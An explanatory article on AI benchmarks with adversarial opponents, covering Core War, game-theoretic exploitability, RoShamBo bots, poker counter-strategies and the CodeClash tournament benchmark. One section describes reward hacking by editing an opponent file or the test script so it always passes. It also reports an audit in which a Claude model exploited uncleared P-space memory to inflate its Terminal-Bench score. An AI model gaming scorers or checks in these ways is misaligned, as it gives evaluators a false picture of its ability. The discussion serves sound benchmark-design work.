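# Benchmark Tasks with Adversarial Opponents: What Counts as a Good Solution and How Cheating Is Prevented

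## What changes when a task has an opponent

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring procedure, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Most programming benchmarks run the AI system's code against tests fixed in advance, and the code passes or fails. In a smaller group of benchmarks, the system's program faces an opponent. It plays a game against another program, or has to withstand someone looking for bugs in it, and its score drops when the opponent does well. Code that would pass a fixed test can fail here because the opponent may exploit a weakness that no test covers.

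### The parts of an evaluation

The *agent* is the AI model being evaluated, which works in several steps with tools such as a terminal. The software that connects a model to its tools affects the results. For this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, scores on that benchmark belong to the model and this software together, never to the model alone. The agent hands in a *submission*, which can be a program, a patch, or a running service that it has defended. The *scorer*, which many papers call a verifier, is the code or model that turns recorded behaviour into a score.

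Terminal-Bench, a widely used collection of command-line tasks (89 in version 2.0), is a simple example of this structure. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container in which the agent works, a test suite that checks the outcome, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

An *opponent* is a program or another agent whose success lowers the submission's score. The *arena* is the software that runs the two against each other and records what happens. If a submission faces several opponents, they are called its *field*. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation protocol as P = {E, I, S, V}: the environment, the flow of information to the agent, the scoring function, and the means of verifying that the agent earned its credit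 through the ability under study. An opponent affects all four. It is part of the environment, what the agent can find out about it is part of the information flow, its results feed the scoring function, and verification has to cover one more program that an agent might tamper with.

An opponent also changes what a score means. In a *static benchmark*, the tests do not respond to the submission, so the score of a submission x depends on x alone. With an opponent y, the score is a function u(x, y), for instance the share of rounds that x wins against y. The same x may win 80% of rounds against one opponent and 20% against another. So nobody can state how good x is without also stating which program y was and whether y's author had seen x.

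### Four kinds of opponent

The least adversarial opponent is a fixed program whose code the agent can read. The agent can study it, play practice matches against it, and design a submission around how it plays. A requirement such as "win three rounds in four against this file" is close to an ordinary static test because the file is the same for everyone and never improves, and the interaction takes place only within each match. Fixed sets of opponents also become outdated. Players of the programming game Core War keep several public sets of test opponents, and *The Corewar Benchmarks* page on corewar.info now describes the oldest, a set of 12 programs, as a bit out of date.

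Designers can also keep the fixed program hidden until scoring, so the agent has to prepare for a range of plausible opponents and can't rely on a trick that works against only one. How well the program stays hidden depends on how much feedback the agent gets. Shao and colleagues cite a task from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which error reports on more than 400 submissions were enough to reconstruct targets that the designers had meant to conceal. That task had no opponent, but an agent with unlimited scored matches could presumably learn how a hidden opponent plays in the same way.

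A rival that changes between rounds is harder to prepare for. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark of tournaments between language models, each round has an editing phase, in which the agents revise their code, and a competition phase, in which those programs compete. A flaw that does no harm in the first round can lead to a loss in a later one, once the rival agent has read the match logs.

The most demanding opponent is a searcher that sees the finished submission before attacking it, such as a security tester with the source code or a test writer looking for an input that breaks a particular program. Here y depends on x, and a perfect searcher would find the submission's worst case, min u(x, y) over every possible y. Game theorists use the term exploitability for how far that worst case falls below the result of perfect play. Real searchers have limited skill and time, so a submission may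 survive only because the searcher was weak. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* runs a series of such searches, in which language models adapt Core War programs to defeat a growing history of earlier winners.

### Core War

In Core War, which D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984, two programs called warriors share one memory, the core. The core has 8,000 addresses in Dewdney's description, which Coding Horror's *Core War* reprints in part. Players write warriors in Redcode, a small assembly language in which every instruction fills exactly one address. A simulator places the two warriors at random positions, so that neither program contains the other's location, and then alternates between them, executing one instruction at a time.

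Instructions can copy, add, compare and jump, and a warrior may overwrite its enemy's code. DAT holds data and cannot run, so any process that reaches one dies. A warrior can start more processes with the SPL instruction, and it loses the round when all its processes have died. If both warriors survive to the cycle limit, the round is a draw, according to Corewar Docs' *Corewar Guide*. A match usually has many rounds, and pMARS, a common simulator, rotates the starting order after each one for fairness, according to manpath.be's manual page *PMARS(6)*.

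The simplest attack is to bomb blindly. Dewdney's four-line warrior Dwarf, which Corewar Docs print in full, adds 4 to a pointer, copies a DAT to the address at the pointer, and jumps back to the start. In a core of 8,000 it hits every fourth address, 2,000 in all. Dwarf is itself four instructions long, so when the pointer wraps around, it lands on Dwarf's own bomb and never on its three working instructions. Each bomb takes three instructions, so a full sweep takes 6,000 of Dwarf's turns. A stationary program can fit between the bombs only if it has fewer than four instructions.

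Bombers (players also call them stones) have two main rivals. A replicator, or paper, runs many copies of itself across the core, so some keep running when a bomb destroys one. A scanner, or scissors, looks for occupied memory and usually overwrites what it finds with SPL instructions, which make the enemy spawn useless processes. All of a warrior's processes share its one instruction per cycle, so the useful ones slow almost to a halt, and the scanner can then kill them with DATs.

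The nicknames reflect the results. According to the community guide *Strategy*, paper performs well against stones but loses to scissors, while scissors are often large and lose to stones, which are small and fast. These results are *non-transitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the three types can't be ranked from best to worst. These are tendencies, and hybrids make them less clear. Some of the most successful warriors ever written combine a stone with imps, tiny programs that only copy themselves forward through memory and are hard to kill. The paper *Digital Red Queen* (2026) points out that Core War is Turing-complete, which means a warrior can in principle carry out any computation, so no list of types can be complete.

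### One warrior against several classics

Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes a Core War task called winning-avg-corewars. The agent writes a single warrior that must reach a set win rate against each of several classic programs. The best-known account of these targets comes from outside the benchmark's team, in *CoreWars Warrior Development*, a set of instructions for coding agents by the company Letta. Letta gives targets of 75% and 33% without stating which opponents each applies to. The lower target is presumably for an opponent that is hard to kill.

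Letta's method starts with reading the source code of its opponents, which are fixed. The one it describes, stone.red, bombs every fourth address. The file name and interval match Stone, a well-known warrior by Matthew Householder, but they don't prove that the two are the same program. beej.us' *MY FIRST COREWAR BOOK* explains that the pointer in Householder's version moves by a much larger step than Dwarf's to spread the bombs better against large opponents. The step is 5,084, and its greatest common factor with 8,000 is 4, so the bombs still fall on every fourth address, in a scattered order.

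A target based on wins is stricter than it looks because draws do not count towards it. In *Ready Gladiator 1*, siunam describes entering a four-line bomber against the original one-instruction Imp for an exercise in a 2023 hacking competition. The bomber won 22 of 100 rounds, drew 78 and lost none, which was enough to solve the exercise. A record like this would miss both of Letta's levels.

A change that helps a warrior against one opponent can hurt it against another. Suppose an agent has a four-instruction bomber that does badly against a replicator, and adds 36 instructions of scanning code to deal with it. The original program covered one of the 2,000 addresses that stone.red bombs. If the bombs fall in an effectively random order, stone.red needs about 1,000 of them on average to hit the program. The enlarged program covers ten of those addresses, so the first hit comes after about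 180 bombs on average. The scanning code may well improve the result against the replicator, but it makes the warrior much easier for stone.red to hit.

Adding imps may keep a warrior alive after an enemy has destroyed everything else in it, which turns losses into draws, but the imps also take up turns. In the simplest arrangement, one bombing process that shares its turns with three imps runs at a quarter of its former speed, so Dwarf's sweep takes 24,000 turns instead of 6,000. The imps improve results against an opponent that used to win, but they turn some wins into draws against one that the bomber used to beat in good time, and the warrior may slip below its target against that opponent.

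Letta therefore tells agents to test against every opponent after every change, over at least 100 rounds. Even over 100 rounds, with random starting positions, a warrior whose true win rate is exactly 75% would fall short of 75 wins a little under half the time. An agent therefore needs a margin above 75% against each opponent and cannot simply give up wins against one to gain wins against another until every win rate is just 75%.

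Strong agents can pass this task. In Terminal-Bench's published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through Codex CLI, passed all five of its trials. This version of the benchmark has since become much less useful for measuring agents. The evaluation firm Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, last updated in June 2026, lists it as archived because scores had saturated, and the series has moved on to a 66-task version in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. An opponent therefore doesn't by itself make a task hard, at least when the agent can read the opponent's code and practice against it, and a pass doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

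### Exploiting the opponent and exploiting the scorer

An agent that reads stone.red, works out the bombing interval and lays out its own code to survive is exploiting how the opponent plays. This is the kind of solution the task is meant to encourage, and the warrior still has to win its rounds. An agent that edits stone.red so that it crashes on its first instruction, or changes the test script so that it always reports a pass, can get the same score without having to compete. This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining score without doing the intended task, by exploiting a flaw in the scorer or its surroundings.

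Core War permits some very hostile conduct, so a hostile move is not necessarily cheating. The simulator pMARS gives each competing program, called a warrior, a small private memory, P-space, that survives from one round to the next. Before each round, the simulator writes the previous result into it. In a match between two warriors, this is 0 for a loss, 1 for a win and 2 for a draw. As corewar.info's *P-Space* page explains, an opponent cannot write to this memory directly, but it can capture a warrior's processes and make them run code that writes to it. Players call this brainwashing and treat it as a hazard that a competent author prepares for.

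Shao and colleagues audited a harder case involving P-space, a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the Terminal-Bench task. The scorer played each opponent in a block of 100 rounds and left P-space intact throughout. The agent noticed this and wrote a warrior that alternates between two prepared strategies in the early rounds, counts the wins for each, and then stays with the better one. The auditors class this as a loophole in the evaluation software and the score as misleading, because the task was meant to test the ability to design one robust warrior. In their view, a score can be a poor measure even when the agent breaks no rule, as here.

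Core War players would probably not consider it cheating for a warrior to choose its plan according to earlier results. *Strategy* lists the "p-switcher", a warrior that does this, among the ordinary openings, and corewar.info describes choosing a strategy as by far the most common use of P-space. The guide is more critical of the "handshake", which raises a warrior's score without requiring it to beat somebody else's program, as a p-switcher must. In a handshake, a warrior detects that it is fighting a copy of itself, and one copy terminates itself. The survivor gets a perfect record, which the guide describes as artificial inflation of the score.

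The auditors have a stronger case about what the pass shows. A warrior that learns across rounds can't do so if the arena clears its memory after each one, so its score is weak evidence of how either strategy would do alone. How much of the score depended on switching is unknown, because Core War is not among the five cases in which Shao and colleagues measured the inflation. They recommend random opponents and starting seeds, and a reset of persistent memory between rounds. Designers who want a single fixed strategy can change the rules in these ways. Until they do, a warrior that switches strategies is a legal entry. An edited copy of stone.red would be illegal under either set of rules.

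## Hard to exploit or good at exploiting: two standards for a solution

The disagreement over P-space is partly about whether a good warrior should hold up against any opponent or adapt to the one it faces. Game theorists measure the first quality by a strategy's score against the worst possible opponent, and the second by its average score against a field of opponents. A strategy can rank first on one measure and in the lower half on the other.

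### Average score, worst case and equilibrium

Suppose a submission x meets a field of n opponents, y₁ to yₙ. Its average score is

A(x) = [u(x, y₁) + … + u(x, yₙ)] / n

and its worst-case score is

W(x) = min u(x, y) over all y,

where y ranges over every strategy that the rules allow, whether or not anyone has entered it.

A *best response* to y is any x that makes u(x, y) as large as possible. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, all equilibria give the first player the same expected score v, called the value of the game. The first player gets at least v on average against any opponent by playing an equilibrium strategy.

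*Exploitability* is the gap between that value and the worst case. In the notation used here, the definition that Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give is

expl(x) = max [v − u(x, y)] over all y = v − W(x).

In a symmetric game, both players have the same options and payoffs, so v = 0 and the formula becomes

expl(x) = max u(y, x) over all y,

which is simply the most that any opponent can win from x. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

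*NashConv* extends the idea from one strategy to a whole set of them, one per player, and to games that are not zero-sum. For each player i, it takes the amount that i would gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put, and adds up these gains:

NashConv(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ [max uᵢ(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)].

The maximum is over player i's alternative strategies x′ᵢ, and x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the other players. The sum is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the two players' exploitabilities added together, and researchers often halve it to get the average per player.

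An equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, the others can hurt a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), the optimal strategy is an open question even in very small multiplayer poker-like games.

### A round robin of rock-paper-scissors

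In rock-paper-scissors, a player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* states that the only equilibrium is to play each move with probability 1/3, and that the value of the game is 0. Whatever the opponent throws, a player using this strategy wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third, so nobody can exploit it. A player that always throws rock has an exploitability of 1 per throw, the maximum, because paper beats it every time.

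In a round robin between a random player, always-rock and always-paper, the random player draws with both opponents on average, and paper beats rock. Always-paper therefore wins the tournament, although it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. It wins because the field includes always-rock, which it beats, but not always-scissors, which it loses to. If always-scissors joined, all four players would tie on average.

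| Player | Exploitability per throw | Total without always-scissors | Total with always-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-rock | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always-paper | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Always-scissors | 1 | not entered | 0 |

Always-paper plays in exactly the same way in both tournaments, and its exploitability doesn't change. (A second copy of always-scissors would even put always-rock in the lead, which is a problem for any rating system.)

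If each pairing lasts for many throws, a player can do better than all four by identifying its opponent. Against the original field of three, it would answer rock with paper and paper with scissors, and total close to +2 per throw. But its responses also follow a pattern, which a cleverer opponent may find and exploit.

### The RoShamBo competitions

Darse Billings devised and organised two RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) programming competitions around this problem, in September 1999 and July 2000, according to ICGA, the computer games association. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes the format. A match lasted 1,000 throws, and a program had one second to play them all. It had access to the full history of the current match but to nothing that identified its opponent.

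Entrants knew in advance that the field would include deliberately weak bots. Some ignored their opponent: one always threw rock, one rotated through the three moves, and one followed the digits of pi. Others had a simple habit, such as always playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Without such bots, an author could have entered a random player and been sure of not losing on average. If everyone had done so, only luck would have separated the entries. With weak bots in the field, a random player can fall far behind, because it only breaks even against them on average while its rivals may gain several hundred throws per match.

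Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first competition. It used a set of predictors to guess the opponent's next move. One counted how often the opponent had played each move. Others searched the match record for an earlier stretch that resembled the latest throws and looked at what had followed. This search had six versions, which compared histories of different lengths.

Iocaine Powder then turned each prediction into six possible plays. If the prediction is rock, the obvious play is paper. An opponent that anticipates paper will throw scissors, so the second play is rock. An opponent that anticipates rock will throw paper, so the third play is scissors. Another step leads back to paper, so three plays cover every depth of second-guessing. The other three come from the same reasoning on the opponent's side, starting with what the opponent might predict Iocaine Powder will throw. Before each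 throw, the program chose whichever of all these plays would have scored the most so far.

The same rule limited its losses. One of the predictors guessed at random, which has an expected score of zero against any opponent. If an opponent beat all the other predictors, their records turned negative, so the rule chose random guessing and the losses stopped growing. Lanctot and colleagues later tested this over 1,000 matches per pairing, and no bot in their collection beat Iocaine Powder by more than 5 throws per match on average.

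Boing Boing (2002) quoted results in which Iocaine Powder came first in all 25 runs of the open tournament and in each of the six sets of 25 in a final among the best programs. A year later, it finished third in the second competition. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended Iocaine Powder's design with more predictors and better history matching.

### Measuring both qualities at once

Lanctot and colleagues turned these programs into a benchmark. It has 43 bots, of which 25 were competition entries and 18 were supplied by the organisers. A player's *population return* is its average net number of throws won in a 1,000-throw match against a bot drawn at random. Its *within-population exploitability* is its largest average loss to any of the 43 bots. The benchmark's overall score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

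These figures are easy to check for one of the weak bots, which plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The best response is to always play rock, which wins 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per throw on average, or 400 per match. This is close to the measured exploitability of 399.8.

| Player | Population return | Largest loss to any bot | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
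| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL (trained on the bots) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| PhasenBott | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |
| Always-rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

The random bot is the hardest of the 43 bots to exploit, but 26 others have a higher return, and it ranks 17th on the overall score. That rank depends on weighting the two measures equally, which Lanctot and colleagues justify by noting that both are in the same units. They add that another setting might call for different weights. RussRocker4 ranks well above the random bot on return but far below it on the overall score, because one opponent's wins minus losses against it exceed half of all throws.

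The exploitability figures depend on how well the opponents in the field exploit each bot, so they can understate its weaknesses. The bot that follows the digits of pi has a recorded loss of 81, but an opponent programmed with the sequence would win all 1,000 throws. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning programs against each bot separately, and these found more weaknesses, raising the average loss from 316 to 420.

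Greenberg and Iocaine Powder do well on both measures, at least against this field. For most of the learning methods, higher returns came with higher exploitability. One family of methods tracks how much better other moves would have done and shifts towards those moves. With no memory of recent throws, the version that was hardest to exploit had a return of 63 and an exploitability of 22. When it treated each possible last pair of throws as a separate situation, the return rose to 168 and the exploitability to 48. Including a second pair of throws added only about 6 to the return but raised the exploitability to 100.

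R-NaD, an algorithm that aims directly at equilibrium, learned a strategy that was fairly hard to exploit but won nothing from the bots. Standard reinforcement-learning agents trained only against copies of themselves did little better, and their overall scores stayed in single digits. An agent trained against all 43 bots did much better, reaching a return of about 220. When the researchers held back ten bots and trained on the other 33, the return against the unfamiliar ten was 120 to 130, so a good part of the skill carried over, but far from all of it.

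PopRL, their best agent, trained against both the bots and a second learner of the same kind. It learned to exploit weak play by playing the bots, and games against the second learner penalized the habits it picked up in doing so. PopRL also had to predict which opponent it was facing, which improved its returns. It still finished just behind Iocaine Powder, a program more than twenty years older.

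The language model in the table had no training for the game. The researchers gave Chinchilla, a family of models from 2022, a one-sentence description and the history of the match, took its most likely continuation as a prediction of the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats it. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, would have placed fourth among the bots. Its return was only slightly higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter version (201.0 against 198.6), but its exploitability was much lower (45.8 against 165.4). An average score alone would have hidden nearly all of that improvement. Chinchilla is several generations old, so these results don't show how today's much stronger models would do. The 45.8 also understates the worst case, because this player never randomises, and anyone who ran the same model on the same prompt could predict each move and win every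 throw.

### Trusting a model of the opponent, up to a point

A player with a good guess about its opponent can try to exploit that opponent while limiting the damage if the guess is wrong. The *restricted Nash response* of Johanson and colleagues does this using a model of the opponent, built, for example, from watching an earlier version of the same program. It is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the player most. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

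Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the model is always-rock.

- If p is below 1/3, the answer is to play at random. The opponent can use its free throws to fill in paper and scissors until its play is even overall, which leaves nothing to exploit.
- If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the answer is paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third, and never scissors. This wins 2/3 per throw if the model is right and loses at most 1/3 if it is wrong.
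- If p is above 2/3, the answer is always paper, which wins 1 per throw if the model is right and can lose 1 if it is wrong.

The mixed strategy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain while taking on one-third of the possible risk. Johanson and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in poker, where exploiting the model slightly less made a strategy much less exploitable. The tradeoff is less favorable in matching pennies, which *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyzes. In this game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who is certain of the opponent's move, and puts weight λ on the best response and the rest on random play, gains λ if the prediction is right and loses λ if the opponent does the opposite, so any increase in the possible gain increases the possible loss by the same amount.

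For any p above zero, the method guarantees that no strategy at least as hard to exploit as its solution earns more against the model. Suppose x is the restricted Nash response, and some x′ is no more exploitable than x but earns more against the model. In the modified game, x faces the model part of the time and its own worst opponent the rest of the time. Against that opponent, x′ does at least as well as x, because its worst case is no worse. Against the model, it does better. So x′ would earn more than x in the modified game, which contradicts x being a best response there.

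The guarantee doesn't show how to choose p, and it applies to the model, not the actual opponent. Johanson and colleagues therefore tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who folds every hand loses 750 of these units. They built approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically after watching five million hands of each. The response to a program called A60, a failed experiment of their own, won 2,170 per hand against it but lost to every other opponent. The other six responses all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557, even though A60 was a terrible player by the worst-case standard. A near-equilibrium program, CFR5, beat A60 by just 93 but lost to none of the seven.

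They then built restricted Nash responses, with p set so that each had an exploitability of about 100. The one aimed at A60 still won 582 against it and did reasonably well against the other opponents. Averaged over all eight opponents, the plain best responses lost about 63 per hand, while the restricted ones won about 56, the same as CFR5. The restricted responses therefore avoided the losses that best responses suffer when the opponent model is usually wrong, but they did no better than the safe strategy, CFR5.

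The gain came when the player could find out which counter-strategy suited its opponent. In matches of 1,000 hands, the researchers used a rule to choose among four counter-strategies according to how each was doing. With restricted Nash responses, the player beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium player did, but it did poorly against them with plain best responses. Watching a rival for millions of hands is rarely possible, and Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, developed a related method that performs well even with very little data.

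### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response carries some risk from the first hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an algorithm can profit from an opponent's mistakes without putting the value of the game at risk, disproving a conjecture the same two researchers had made in an early paper. Jeary and Turrini explain that the solution relies on *gifts*. An opponent makes a gift when its strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player, so that the player earns more than the value of the game without taking any risk.

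The algorithm keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. After each round, it adds the player's expected winnings for that round minus the value of the game. Using expected winnings excludes luck, and the algorithm calculates them against the most harmful opponent strategy that fits what the player has seen. In one version, the player uses an equilibrium strategy until k covers the exploitability of the best response to its current model of the opponent, then plays that best response. If the attempt fails, the player loses only what the opponent had already given away, so its expected winnings over the whole match never fall below the value of the game.

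In rock-paper-scissors with an added rule that a late throw loses, an opponent that throws late once raises the player's balance from 0 to 1. The player can then risk one throw of pure paper if it suspects rock. The balance returns to 0 if the opponent plays scissors and rises to 2 if it plays rock, which allows further attempts.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move is a best response to the random player, even rock a thousand times in a row. So k stays at zero and the algorithm plays at random for the whole match. In the round robin it would total 0 and finish behind always-paper.

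Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, get around this by allowing a small loss. They also note that Ganzfried and Sandholm prove their algorithms are safe but not how much they will win. The algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* mixes an equilibrium strategy with a learned one, which starts with a tiny weight. That weight doubles each time the equilibrium strategy has done much worse than an alternative. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses every move, the expected loss stays below a constant however long the match lasts. Against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy, winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

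The second half of that guarantee needs a long match. For 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm's settings give the learned strategy a starting weight of about 1/141. Against always-rock, that weight would first double after about 560 throws and would still be under 1.5% at the end. The growth is slow partly because the algorithm assumes that a player learns only its own result. In RoShamBo, a player also sees the opponent's move, so it knows what every alternative would have earned and can use older methods that exploit this information. Iocaine Powder had no proven guarantee, and it averaged a win of 255 in matches of that length.

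Large games create another difficulty, because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst case of whatever strategy the player already has, and require that exploitation never make things worse than that. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar condition. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), the player starts from a strategy with a certified worst case, v_ref, and may use any strategy x with

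W(x) ≥ v_ref − ρ,

where ρ is the loss it is willing to risk. The limit also applies to moves that the player makes only to learn about its opponent. For programs that compete in something like Core War, this is the more realistic form of safety, though it still requires someone to establish the worst case of the starting strategy.

### Which tasks call for which standard

The argument for the average score is that a submission will meet particular opponents, which may not include the one that would beat it most heavily. Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can be a poor guide to results against a variety of opponents, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. For example, A60 was highly exploitable, but it beat six programs that had been built to exploit other opponents. Exploitability can also fail to separate good programs from bad ones. In repeated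 rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic program has the maximum exploitability, whether it always throws rock or predicts its opponent well.

The argument for judging a solution by its worst case is that the result doesn't depend on who enters. In a two-player zero-sum game, no change to the field can turn an equilibrium strategy into a losing one, and nobody can raise its measured quality by adding weak opponents. The worst case also accounts for rivals that adapt. Always-paper has the best total in the three-player round robin, but it would lose that lead once a rival read its code and switched to scissors.

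When a task has one fixed opponent that the agent can read, the right answer is a best response, and guarding against other opponents adds nothing to the score. Terminal-Bench's Core War task has several opponents, and a solution is judged by its smallest margin over any of them, which is a worst case over a short, known list.

If a task draws hidden opponents from a population that the agent knows something about, the average result is the natural standard. The designer then has to choose the population carefully, because exploitation earns a lot against weak programs and little against near-perfect ones. Reporting the worst result next to the average, as Lanctot and colleagues do, takes almost no extra work once the matches have been played.

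When rivals revise their programs between rounds, an agent has to compromise between exploiting them and being hard to exploit, because its evidence from earlier matches may be out of date by the next round. Restricted Nash responses and safe exploitation address this situation. An agent that edits code usually can't solve the equations behind these methods, but it can keep a sound default program and depart from it only as far as the match logs justify.

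A finished submission that an attacker examines should be judged only by its worst case. A network service that blocks 99 attacks but not the hundredth still lets the attacker in, so a 99% average is misleading.

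## Tournaments in which agents write the competing programs

*CodeClash* tests how well language models cope with a rival that revises its program between rounds. Two agents each write a program for the same game and compete in a 15-round tournament. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and Cornell released the benchmark in November 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML published it in 2026.

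### One round, step by step

Both agents begin a tournament with the same starter code. It includes the game's documentation, the software that runs matches, and a simple working program, so an agent can compete in the first round without changing anything. The prompt describes the game in only a few sentences. The agent has to find out the rest, including which commands start a practice match, because the researchers wanted to test whether models can work from a broad goal.

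In the edit phase, each agent changes its own code for up to 30 turns. In each turn, the agent writes a short explanation and one terminal command, then sees the command's output. The researchers left out the special editing tools that many agent systems supply, because such tools can suit some models better than others. A session also ends if the model uses $1 of computation. This cap was meant to limit spending and discourage agents from filling their context with whole files, but no session in the study reached it.

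The arena then checks that each program can run. For example, a BattleSnake program must contain a function that returns a move, and a RoboCode program must compile. If one program fails the check, the other wins without playing, and if both fail, the round is a draw. The benchmark needed this rule because models sometimes broke their own programs by accident in early trials.

The arena also shuffles the order of the players. To test whether any game favours one position, the researchers entered two unchanged copies of the starter code in a fixed order for 25 rounds and checked whether each won about half. Only MIT Battlecode 2025, which is not part of the main study, favoured one side, and shuffling removed the advantage. The arena still shuffles in every game because a new map or board size could bring the problem back.

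The two programs usually play 1,000 games per round because most of the games involve chance, and the one that wins more games wins the round. Playing this many games makes a round sensitive to small differences in strength. A program with a 52% chance of winning each game, with no draws, would win about 89% of such rounds. But a 501 to 499 result counts as much as a 1,000 to 0 result, so the number of rounds won is a poor measure of how much stronger one program is than the other.

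Finally, the arena copies the logs into both codebases. These logs are an agent's only new information about its opponent, whose source code stays hidden in the standard setting. Their detail varies by game. A BattleSnake log records the whole board at every turn, while a Core War log mostly gives results and doesn't trace what the warriors did.

A model carries nothing from one edit phase to the next except what it saved in the codebase, such as notes, scripts and old versions of its program. The prompt warns the model about this and suggests leaving notes, but the model has to decide what to save and how. Many models did this badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files in an average tournament and never used about 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its BattleSnake codebases held 52 files by the last round, including 13 scripts with names beginning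 "analyze", most of which did the same job on different logs.

### The best model depends on the game

The main study covers eight models from 2025. Each of the 28 possible pairs played ten tournaments in each of six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament, and a tie goes to the model that won a round most recently.

Besides Core War and no-limit Texas Hold'em poker, the programs play four games on a board or battlefield. In BattleSnake, each program steers a snake that has to outlast the other snake on a small grid. Halite programs compete for territory, RoboCode programs control tanks, and RobotRumble programs command teams of robots. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

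| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker | BattleSnake | Halite | RobotRumble | RoboCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1470 | 1408 | 1423 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1339 | 1522 | 1293 | 1409 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1357 | 1576 | 1309 | 1338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1253 | 1111 | 1361 | 1033 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1369 | 1185 | 1092 | 1217 |
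| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1115 | 1186 | 1044 | 1315 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 833 | 824 | 1016 | 1033 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 860 | 784 | 1057 | 890 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first overall and won 69.9% of its tournaments, but it ranks fourth in poker. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini ranks second in poker and BattleSnake and last in Core War. The overall ratings give Sonnet 4.5 about a 54% chance of winning a tournament against GPT-5, but the ratings for each game put that chance at about 93% in Core War and 12% in poker.

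The overall order therefore depends on which games the designers chose. A benchmark with only Halite and poker would have put GPT-5 first and Sonnet 4.5 third by average rating. The bottom of the table is more stable. Grok Code Fast and Qwen3 Coder take the last two places in three of the six games, and neither ranks above fifth in any game.

More players make the results less stable. The researchers ran 20 Core War tournaments with six of the models competing at once. The final order was close to that of the two-player version, with GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapping positions. But the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player Core War. Some of this difference is expected by chance, because if every round were pure luck, the winner would change five times in six with six players and half the time with two. Even allowing for that, leads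 were harder to keep with six players.

### What happens after a loss

Models seldom recovered quickly from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For OpenAI's o3, the rate fell from 65% to 26%. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. The researchers concluded that models do not reconsider their strategy or adapt to an opponent after their first approach fails.

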